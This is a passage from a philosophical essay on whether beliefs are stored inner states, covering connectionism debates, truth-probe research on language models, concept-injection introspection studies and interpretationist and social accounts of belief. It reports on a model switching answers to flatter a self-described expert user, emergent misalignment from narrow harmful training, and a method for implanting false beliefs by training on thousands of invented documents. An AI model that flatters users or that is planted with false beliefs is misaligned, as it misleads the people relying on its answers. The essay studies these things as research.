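Egan accepts that people think of beliefs as inner causes, and she grants something like propositional modularity. But she denies that this commits them to any view about how the brain or its computations produce those causes. The network has no separate part for each proposition. This prevents a representation of a single proposition from being a cause only if representations must be separate parts to be causes, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that they must.

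She compares beliefs to genes. A gene can have its own effect on an organism even if chemists would not count the chemicals that make it up as a natural unit. Her example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, is a poor one, because biologists have known since the 1950s that the abnormal protein differs from the normal one in a single amino acid. A better example is a queue at a bus stop, which causes the driver to pull over although physics has no laws about queues.

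Her evidence about what people are committed to comes partly from psychology. Children can attribute beliefs and desires to others by age six or seven, but nobody has found that they have opinions about whether inner causes must have separate parts. Adults agree strikingly often about who believes what, though most know nothing about how beliefs work. People who thought beliefs were made of "soulstuff" could explain and predict their neighbours' behaviour as well as anyone else.

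Egan thinks that having beliefs takes more than behaving as if one had them. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a human being because Martian scientists are moving its limbs and speech organs by remote control. We could predict its behaviour by pretending that it had beliefs, but the behaviour would come from the Martians' beliefs and not from any of its own. Similarly, a court would not convict a man of murder if a hypnotist had completely controlled him. So she thinks that everyday psychology could be false of a system, but only if the system's behaviour did not come from its own inner states.

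Martin Davies argued that common sense demands more than this. Someone who learns that Oscar is a bachelor can infer that he is unmarried, and can make the same inference about Elmer. Davies thought that a single inner state must explain both inferences, because both show that the person has the concept of a bachelor. Networks may have no such state. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky wrote that the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar would contain related but different patterns for coffee. Egan replies that people may well think one ability lies behind both inferences, but they have no view about the mechanism, which is cognitive science's job to find.

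Like Bogdan's reply, Egan's is less convincing when someone has two reasons, as Clouseau does. She mentions a simple network in which a researcher could add or delete a single representation, even though it has no separate location. This answers the claim that beliefs come and go one at a time, but it doesn't show how two beliefs could both be present in the same network while someone reasoned from only one. If nothing in Clouseau's brain made it true that he had reasoned from his belief that the train was out of service, then a claim we ordinarily make about him would be false, whether or not anyone had a theory about brains. But that claim would be about his reasons on that occasion, and he could still have the belief.

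### Bereiter's reply

Educational psychologists have a practical interest in the same dispute. Bereiter welcomes the result that Ramsey and colleagues present as a threat, because he wants a picture of the mind without stored beliefs and thinks connectionism supplies one.

*Our Oldest Unchallenged Folk Theory at Last Faces Its Day of Reckoning* explains why a teacher might want to treat beliefs as items in the mind. Alfred is asked to add 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. His teacher can see that he added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. It is convenient to think of this as a faulty rule in Alfred's mind and to try to replace it with the correct one. But Alfred also failed to notice that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so adding something to 1/2 can't produce it. Teachers say that a child who notices this has number sense. Bereiter argues that number sense belongs to the whole system and is not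 a fact, a rule or any other item that a teacher could put into the mind. He complains that curriculum guides either leave the term unexplained or break it down into exercises no different from ordinary arithmetic.

Some cognitive scientists have tried to explain understanding by positing very large mental items called schemas. A child's schema for fractions would contain everything the child knew about them, in an organised form. Bereiter objects that this gives teachers no idea how to create a good schema or repair a bad one.

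Unlike Ramsey and colleagues, he sees no need to give up mental words. He compares the mind to an economy. We can say that an economy is growing without expecting to find it as one more object alongside the factories and shops. He calls the container view obsolete, not wrong, and likens it to an old computer that is still good enough for many everyday jobs. For example, it helps a family keep track of the fact that Uncle Roscoe thinks hospitals are dangerous while his children want him to have an operation.

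A theory of the mind has to allow for knowledge that is hard to divide into items, such as number sense, and also for fairly separate items, such as Alfred's rule. If Alfred gives the same kind of wrong answer to one sum after another, and his teacher can correct this without changing how he spells or subtracts, then whatever in him produces those answers is fairly separate from the rest.

Bereiter also keeps more of the container view than he suggests. A trained network has no separate item for each fact, but it does store weights when it is not in use, and its later answers depend on them. He describes a knowledgeable brain as one that can retain the results of experience and use them. That description also fits an immune system, which responds faster to measles the second time, though nobody thinks it knows anything about measles.

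## What has been found inside language models

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden code in their networks would undermine their case against beliefs. Researchers have since looked for something similar in language models. These models are easier to examine than brains because a researcher with the weights can read every activation, change some of them and rerun the same question. Much of this research looks for a systematic difference between a model's activations for true sentences and those for false ones.

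### How to train a probe for truth

A language model processes text in stages called layers. In each layer, every word and punctuation mark has its own list of activations, which can include information from earlier words. The activations for the full stop in "The city of Paris is in France." can therefore carry information about the whole sentence.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on such activations as follows:

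1. They took 1,594 statements about which country a city is in, half of them true and half false, and set aside 478 for testing.
2. They fed each statement into Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers, and recorded the 4,096 activations for the final full stop in every layer.
3. For each layer, they worked out the average activations over the training statements and subtracted them from each list.
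4. They trained one probe per layer on the remaining 1,116 statements. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds the results to get a score, z. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to bring these probabilities closer to the correct labels, and leaves the language model as it was.
5. They ran the probes on the 478 statements they had set aside.

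Suppose there were only two activations, and training gave them the weights 2 and −1. A sentence with the activations 1.5 and 1 would score 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, which gives a probability of about 0.88. A sentence with −1 and 0.5 would score −2.5, which gives about 0.08. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction, and sentences that lie farther along it get higher scores.

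Poulis and colleagues measured a probe's success by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement higher than every true one gets 0.

An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using its activations, probes could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations may only have recorded the moves, and the probes may have learned to work out the board from them. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations so that a probe would classify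 a black square as white. If the model's next moves then suit the altered board, the model was using the representation.

### From one truth direction to two

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers that could tell true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein recall testing this result with negated sentences. The original test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, adding negated sentences cut the accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the classifiers had some training on other negated sentences. The classifiers had evidently detected some other property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

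Friedman and Duede (2026) summarise later work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that sufficiently large models have a truth direction that carries over from one set of statements to another. Lennart Bürger and colleagues then proposed that there are two. One separates true statements from false ones whatever their wording, and the other does the same for affirmative sentences but is reversed for sentences containing "not".

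Poulis and colleagues think that the pair of directions describes only one stage of the model's processing. Their probes for affirmative sentences were almost perfect from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they classified nearly all negated sentences the wrong way round. At layer 7, the direction that "not" reverses accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation connected with truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers the general direction became dominant. Perhaps the early layers encode the association between Paris and France, and the model processes the "not" only later.

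### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an inner representation should meet before we call it a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs;
- coherence: it is roughly consistent, so that a statement and its negation do not both count as true, and it treats different wordings of the same claim alike;
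- uniformity: it takes the same form for different subjects, such as cities and numbers;
- use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what text to produce.

They accept that on many theories a person can have beliefs without any such representation. But in 2024 they thought the behaviour of language models was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, whereas the models' internals could be inspected.

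The evidence for accuracy is good when the facts are simple but weaker when the model has to keep track of something. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Probes also worked well on sums with one operation but badly on sums with three. These results don't necessarily count against the condition, because small models may be unable to do such tasks without writing out the steps, and the largest model in the study had about 9 billion weights.

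A more serious difficulty is that the true statements in any usable test also share other properties. "Paris is in France" is true, easy to check online, and accepted by nearly everyone. Researchers cannot use disputed claims to separate these properties, because they need to know the right answers to label the statements.

Studies since the failure with negation have found more coherence. Poulis and colleagues' probes handled both "not" and "and" in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. But coherence alone isn't enough to identify beliefs, because a well-constructed novel is coherent too.

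Uniformity is the most disputed condition. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on others, but the truth directions for different kinds of task were nearly at right angles to each other. The wording of the request can also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question.

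In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reply that such angles can be misleading. The activations they studied had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them, so two directions can differ greatly without affecting the results. After adjusting for this, they found that the similarity between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data.

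Researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. To collect examples of flattery, they asked the model science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its original answer. Probes trained on the other kinds of statement hardly distinguished these cases, scoring about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on every kind.

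Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions of many degrees of generality, which makes the earlier results compatible. But they also suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of several narrow ones, since a probe fitted to thousands of activations could combine them.

Their test of use supports the same conclusion. They pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along each direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one. The narrow directions raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Neither effect was large enough to change answers reliably. The general direction therefore does poorly on use, although it best meets the condition of uniformity.

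Other evidence that models use these representations is stronger. Herrmann and Levinstein describe experiments in which Marks and Tegmark replaced activations for truth with activations for falsehood and checked whether the model became worse at judging statements. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers and found that the readings helped predict whether a model would take an answer back. The readings sometimes differed from the facts, as they should if the probes were detecting what the model takes to be true.

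Whether a model uses an inner representation remains hard to test because how a belief affects behavior also depends on desires, as Chisholm argued against Ryle. Researchers can predict what changing a belief will do only if they know what else is guiding the model.

### Implanting a false fact

Instead of looking for facts a model already has, researchers can give it a false one and see how far the effects spread. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). They compared three methods:

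- prompting: instructions at the start of the conversation assert the claim as persuasively as possible;
- direct editing: an algorithm changes selected weights, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake;
- training on documents: the model trains on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other texts that fit the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

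Without the ordinary pages and a special marker at the start of each invented document, the model mentioned the implanted claim too often when answering unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the false claim affected other tasks. They asked the model with the false belief about cakes to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompting and training on documents usually produced answers that fitted the claim, but direct editing did not. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers left out those it found ambiguous.

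They then challenged the model by telling it that it had been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, or by having another model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept to it and often tried to persuade their opponent. In Qwen 3 32B, a second model they tested, more time to reason made little difference.

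Finally, they applied ordinary truth probes to the model's activations. Whether they had prompted the model or trained it on documents, the probes tended to class the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except when the claim was absurd. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 topics with nothing implanted. They trained probes to tell truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

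A probe can detect a false claim without showing that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probes detected traces of this difference.

For the plausible claims, the models come close to meeting both sides' criteria for belief. A dispositionalist can point to the code, the estimates and the arguments, and a representationalist to the activations. The absurd claims are less clear cases. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's Geraldine is in a similar position about whether her son smokes marijuana. We can describe when the model relies on the false law without deciding which law it really believes.

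### Believing or only accepting

A barrister may assume in court that her client is innocent and build a consistent case on that assumption, yet privately think he did it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers cannot use probes to distinguish it from belief, because acceptance can also guide what a system does, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while what someone accepts varies with what is at stake, so we would have to observe the barrister in other settings to find out what she believes.

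In the study by Slocum and colleagues, probes classed the implanted claims as true in the prompted models, but these models often dropped the claims when challenged. Someone who had looked only at the probes would have concluded that prompting worked as well as training on documents.

Role-play is another case in which a model may say things without believing them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They tested false claims that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light waves. They scored these claims with a probe, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also measured how often the model defended a claim when challenged, and how often it reasoned from the claim when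 answering another question.

The researchers compared three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned from 300 answers in the character's voice. The second, character training, also taught it to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, and to describe itself as the character. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model harmful in general. For the third, the researchers used different claims, and statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities shifted the most.

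| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the first kind of training, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but its activations for the character's false beliefs had hardly shifted. Probes can therefore sometimes distinguish playing a part from taking something to be true. But character training made the model defend its claims at least as often as emergent misalignment did, while shifting the probe score less than half as much. Neither measurement can therefore replace the other.

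Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from behaviour in a wide range of settings and supplement it with probes. They are right that probes alone are not enough. The two studies also show why behaviour in a single setting is not enough, since a model playing Darwin will talk about the ether as confidently as Darwin would have.

### Representing without believing

In the published 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world according to all the leading theories of representation. The models' activations carry information about the world, affect the output and support sensible reasoning. The relations among the models' representations of colours mirror those among the colours. Training also selects for representations that work, much as evolution does.

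But having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for these inconclusive. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. The behaviour of models in games suggests plans of action, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not find it decisive. The oven code shows that an implanted claim can guide a practical task as well as an answer to a question. It is better evidence of a stable opinion about cakes than of a goal, because the researchers had told the model what to do.

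In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a different problem. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states that are defective simply for being false, as beliefs are. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not, your belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining it. The model may contain a detailed representation of the world, but that representation serves to help predict the next word. If a false but simpler representation did this better, it would not be defective.

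Companies usually train their models further on people's ratings of the answers. If raters reward truthful answers, the model's inner states may acquire the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they think is true. They also suggest that a model trained on text chosen for its truth might have beliefs, while one trained on text that merely happened to be true would not.

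This last suggestion implies that if two companies trained identical networks on exactly the same true text, one because it was true and the other because it was cheap, only the first network might have beliefs. This is odd, because no probe or conversation could tell the networks apart. Some philosophers would accept it because they think that what a thing is for depends on its history, but the suggestion makes belief useless for explaining what either network does.

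Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. The model is asked "Is it the case that p?", A is the total probability it gives to all the ways of saying yes, and D is the total for all the ways of saying no. They define the strength of its belief in p as A/(A + D). If the yes answers have a probability of 0.6, the no answers 0.2 and evasive answers the rest, the strength is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. They accept that this would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

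Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more doubtful about such measures. Researchers also ask models to state their confidence, or repeat a question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, they infer a confidence of about 95 per cent. Keeling and Street think it quite possible that models have degrees of belief but that these methods generally give the wrong figures.

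### Reporting an injected concept

In the container view, the owner of a mind can also inspect its contents. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for a similar ability in Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activations while it replied.

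A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before using the word, and named the right concept. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections produced no extra yes answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make the model say yes. In one failed trial, the injected concept was the ocean, and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

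In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activations, the model described the word as intended. Its account of itself therefore depended partly on its inner states, which critics of such self-reports might not expect. But the claim that it had intended the word was wrong, because Lindsey had inserted both the word and the pattern.

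The mechanism is still uncertain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found the effect in other models and asked whether a model reports an anomaly merely because the injection makes the text seem unusual to it. It also cites Rivera and Africa, who used a little extra training to enable models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and name 71.2 per cent of concepts they had not been trained on.

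These experiments concern concepts rather than beliefs. The concept "dust" is neither true nor false, and a model that can report that the concept is present may be unable to tell whether it believes that dust causes asthma. The experiments give some support to the claim that a system can have access to its own states. They do not support the claim that this access is private or especially reliable, because the researcher always knew better than the model which concepts were present.

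### Lasting weights and temporary activations

The location claim is true of these models in a modest sense. Their answers come from inside the network, apart from anything they look up, but the layer where a probe works best varies with the task and the wording of the question.

Storage is more complicated, because a truth probe doesn't detect what lasts. An implanted claim about cakes survives from one conversation to the next because implanting it changed the weights, but the probe reads activations, which exist only while the model is processing a sentence. Ramsey and colleagues made the same objection to critics who identified a belief with a temporary pattern in their network. A defender of storage can reply that Kai's belief about snails also needs a lasting state that produces a temporary one when the subject comes up. In this view, the weights store the fact and the activations are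 like remembering it.

The findings offer least support for the idea that each fact is stored separately. A truth direction is shared by many true sentences, so finding one does not reveal a separate item for each fact. Attempts to change facts one at a time are more relevant. Direct editing often changed one consequence of a claim without changing the others. This is only weak evidence against separate storage, because a better editing algorithm might succeed, and the researchers had to break complicated claims into short sentences to use this one. Training on documents worked better, but those documents described the claim's background and consequences as well as the claim itself.

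## Ascribing belief to AI systems from conduct or from social standing

People could tell what their neighbours believed long before anyone could examine a brain, and most people who use language models will never see the models' activations. They can decide whether a system has beliefs from its conduct, meaning what it does and writes, or from its social standing, meaning whether it has a place among people who hold one another to what they say. These methods often give opposite answers for machines, though they nearly always agree for human adults. If a woman turns back because she thinks the shop is shut, for example, we can also ask her for her reasons.

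### The thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed beliefs to machines based on their conduct. He held that saying a machine believes something is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

His simplest example was a thermostat, which can have three beliefs: the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. If it believes the room is too cold, it turns on the heating. It has no beliefs about unrelated subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs.

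McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He thought a theory of belief should start with very simple cases, just as the number system includes zero and one although nobody needs arithmetic to count a single sheep.

A thermostat can even be wrong, since a candle under it will make it turn off the heating in a freezing room. But very little connects its three states to the room. The same device could control the temperature of a tank of water, and its "beliefs" would then be about the tank. Kai's belief about snails, by contrast, is connected to so many other things Kai says and does that it could hardly be about anything else.

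### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, so we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven, even if we don't know what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. We then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

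People who play against chess computers routinely ascribe beliefs to them based on the moves the computers make. Nobody could trace the electrical currents during a game, but any competent player can predict that the computer will take an undefended queen.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Dennett's claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This method, the intentional stance, has to explain the behaviour better than the physical and design stances do. Without that requirement, even a lectern would seem to qualify, because we could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there. Dennett answered that we already knew it would stay put without mentioning beliefs, so the requirement excludes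 the lectern. It probably also excludes the thermostat, whose behaviour we can predict entirely from its design.

On Dennett's view, beliefs are patterns in conduct that exist whether or not an observer needs them, so people would still have beliefs even if some being knew enough physics never to need the intentional stance. He imagined such a being, a Martian, watching a woman answer the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, by calculating the path of every particle, but it has no idea how a human could do it so easily. It has missed a pattern that would have been the same if the men had come by taxi.

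### Names and parties

Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism, which the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have both applied to AI in papers with other co-authors.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) begins with a puzzle about names. A photocopied letter means something only because somebody meant something by the original. Much of what a language model writes might get its meaning from human writing in the same way. But suppose a model searches a company's accounts, finds an error nobody has noticed, and calls it "the Leeds discrepancy". The name refers to the error, although no person has ever used that name. We could explain this easily if the model had beliefs and intentions, and an interpretationist can say that it has them if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald do not claim that such a model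 is conscious or intelligent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are language models inside software that lets them observe, remember and plan. In 2023 researchers put a group of these agents in Smallville, a simulated town. The software saved each agent's observations in a file as ordinary sentences. The model rated their importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day. One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them all and asked what they would like to do at the party.

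It is hard to say what those conversations had in common without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that interpretationists should accept that such agents have beliefs and desires. Dispositionalists should too, unless they think that belief requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. On Schwitzgebel's account, an agent without experiences could at most be a borderline case of a believer.

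The agents also have a file of written sentences, rather like the entries in Otto's notebook. Interpretationists can ignore the file, because they would ascribe the same beliefs to an agent that organised the party without one.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that intelligent conduct is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could discuss Shakespeare or console a widow, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

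Nobody could build the lookup table. If the judge can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, the table needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second, and 1,000ⁿ for turn n. By turn 27 that is 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett thought this was a sufficient answer, because anything that can really keep up such a conversation must be doing something cleverer than looking up replies.

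His answer is enough if conduct is only evidence of belief, since no real machine will mislead us in this way, but not if having beliefs consists in behaving in certain ways, because even an impossible machine can be a counterexample to a definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the philosopher William Child's distinction between two versions of interpretationism. On the pure version, anything we can interpret as a believer is one, so Block's machine has opinions about Shakespeare for an hour. On the supplemented version, the system must also meet background conditions, which could include working out its replies instead of finding them ready-made.

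The supplemented version is more plausible, but it gives up the claim that nothing inside a system matters. The concession is small, because this version rules out Block's machine and Egan's robot, which Martians move by remote control, without requiring a separate symbol for each belief.

Language models are not machines of Block's kind. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, and Block's table would need more entries than that by the fourth turn. A model that replies sensibly for much longer must use the same weights to produce many different answers. It cannot have memorised every sentence, though it may have memorised some, as people memorise proverbs.

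### Everyday ascription and its critics

Users of language models say that a chatbot thinks or wants something, though they have no theory of belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give this habit a qualified defence in *Deflating Deflationism*. They argue that if we had written to a pen-pal for years and found that she had a coherent view of the world, we would think she had a mind even though we had never seen her. We should treat a machine the same way, they say, unless we find a reason not to. They contrast chatbots with rocks and systems that give canned answers to simple questions.

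Critics have offered two kinds of reason, one of which is based on failures. If a pupil does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor will suspect that he has memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes a few words, we should be less confident that it understood it.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but think that critics often apply it too quickly, because a failure may have another cause. Language models were long bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and had no direct access to the letters, so their failure was more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People fail in predictable ways too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was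 Noah.

Other critics object that a model trained on human writing will produce sentences like "I believe" and "I'm worried" whether or not it believes or worries about anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that neither kind of criticism is decisive, and that both tend to assume what they are meant to prove. But the point about training does weaken some of the evidence. A model's statement that it loves the sea is little evidence that it does, since it was trained on thousands of similar statements. If it finds and repairs a fault in a new program, though, the repair is still real, even if the model was trained on a lot of writing about programming.

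Their defence also covers only states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire. They recommend more caution about conscious experience, so the claim that a chatbot thinks the meeting is on Tuesday is easier to defend than the claim that it is lonely.

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, sets out the options for someone deciding whether to talk this way:

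- Mindless machines: it is both false and inappropriate to say that language models have beliefs.
- Mere roleplay: it is false but useful, just as it is useful to say what Hamlet wants while watching the play.
- Minimal cognitive agents: language models have states like beliefs and desires to a limited degree.

People who hold the first view often say a model is just predicting the next word. Shevlin replies that a true description of a mechanism doesn't always make a psychological one redundant. He thinks belief and desire are "shallow" concepts, which apply to a system largely regardless of how it is built, while other mental concepts are "deep" and depend more on what happens inside it. Block's machine is a problem for the view that belief is entirely shallow.

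Shevlin has two objections to the roleplay view. First, companies design chatbots to seem human, so users find it hard to keep thinking of them as fictional. Second, an actor who plays Hamlet normally has opinions of his own, so if a chatbot only plays a character that has beliefs, we still have to say what is playing the character. Shevlin prefers the third view, on which belief varies by degree and in several respects, so a language model could resemble a human believer in one respect and a much simpler system in another. This view is sensible, but it leaves us to decide which respects matter for a given purpose.

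### Keeping score

The American philosopher Robert Brandom starts instead from the fact that speakers are answerable for what they say. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each player keeps score of the others' commitments.

Suppose a station guard says that the train leaves at nine. He has committed himself to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that the train will still be there at ten to nine. A passenger can challenge him. If he has checked the timetable, he is entitled to his claim, and she may repeat it to her husband and refer any doubts back to the guard. If the departure board shows 9.20, the guard has to withdraw the claim or explain the discrepancy. The passenger keeps track of what he is committed and entitled to, and of whether she agrees with him.

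On this account, the guard differs from a parrot that can squawk "nine o'clock" because he can be asked for reasons and knows what would count against him, not because of a hidden item in his head. Brandom explains belief in terms of such commitments. The account fits avowals well, because someone who says "I believe he is at home" is taking a position on where that person is, not merely describing himself. But it also implies that a speaker is committed to everything that follows from what he says, including things he has never noticed and would deny, and we would not normally say that he believes all of these.

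In *Computers, Minds and Conduct* (1995), Graham Button, Jeff Coulter, John Lee and Wes Sharrock applied similar ideas to computers, drawing more on Wittgenstein and Ryle than on Brandom. They argued that no advance in engineering could settle whether computers think, because the difficulty lies in how we use the word "think". We learn such words by applying them to people, in situations where it makes sense to teach, correct or blame them.

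If a pocket calculator shows 13 for seven plus five, we say it is broken, but if a child gives the same answer, we say she has made a mistake and explain what she did wrong. The calculator's output is correct or incorrect only by the rules of arithmetic, which people maintain. This seems right about calculators but is less obvious for a chatbot, which a user can correct in words and which may reply with a reason for its answer.

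### Standing that no behaviour can earn

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that even such a chatbot takes no part in the game. In every exchange between a person and a language model, he says, only the person enforces standards of correctness, and only people are accountable for what happens when somebody acts on an answer. He adds that an answer matters in practice only if a person takes it up, even if only to reject it.

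In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Fenoglio thinks that better models would not change this, only make it easier to forget. A model that could accurately report its own inner states would not change it either, in his view, because a reliable report is still not a commitment that others can hold the model to. He does not think that a model that invents a fact has a false belief. He thinks people have applied a standard of truth to text from a system that never undertook to meet it.

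This claim seems impossible to refute, because Fenoglio would dismiss the evidence as irrelevant even if a model gave reasons, admitted mistakes and kept promises for years. He anticipates this objection and replies that his criterion is "not behavioral but positional". On his account, to make a commitment is to hold a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences. He appeals to Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, as Kripke interpreted it, to argue that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it has this position.

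Part of this reply is convincing. Examining a banknote's paper and ink cannot show that it is legal tender, because a perfect forgery would have the same paper and ink. But we can find out by checking the law and how the bank issued the note. Fenoglio's claim about positions should be testable in the same way, by looking at what people do with language models and whether any of it amounts to holding them to account. He rules out only that a system could acquire such a position by its own performance, and leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems one. That makes his claim about existing models easier to test, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement that the asymmetry follows from what taking part in a language game requires.

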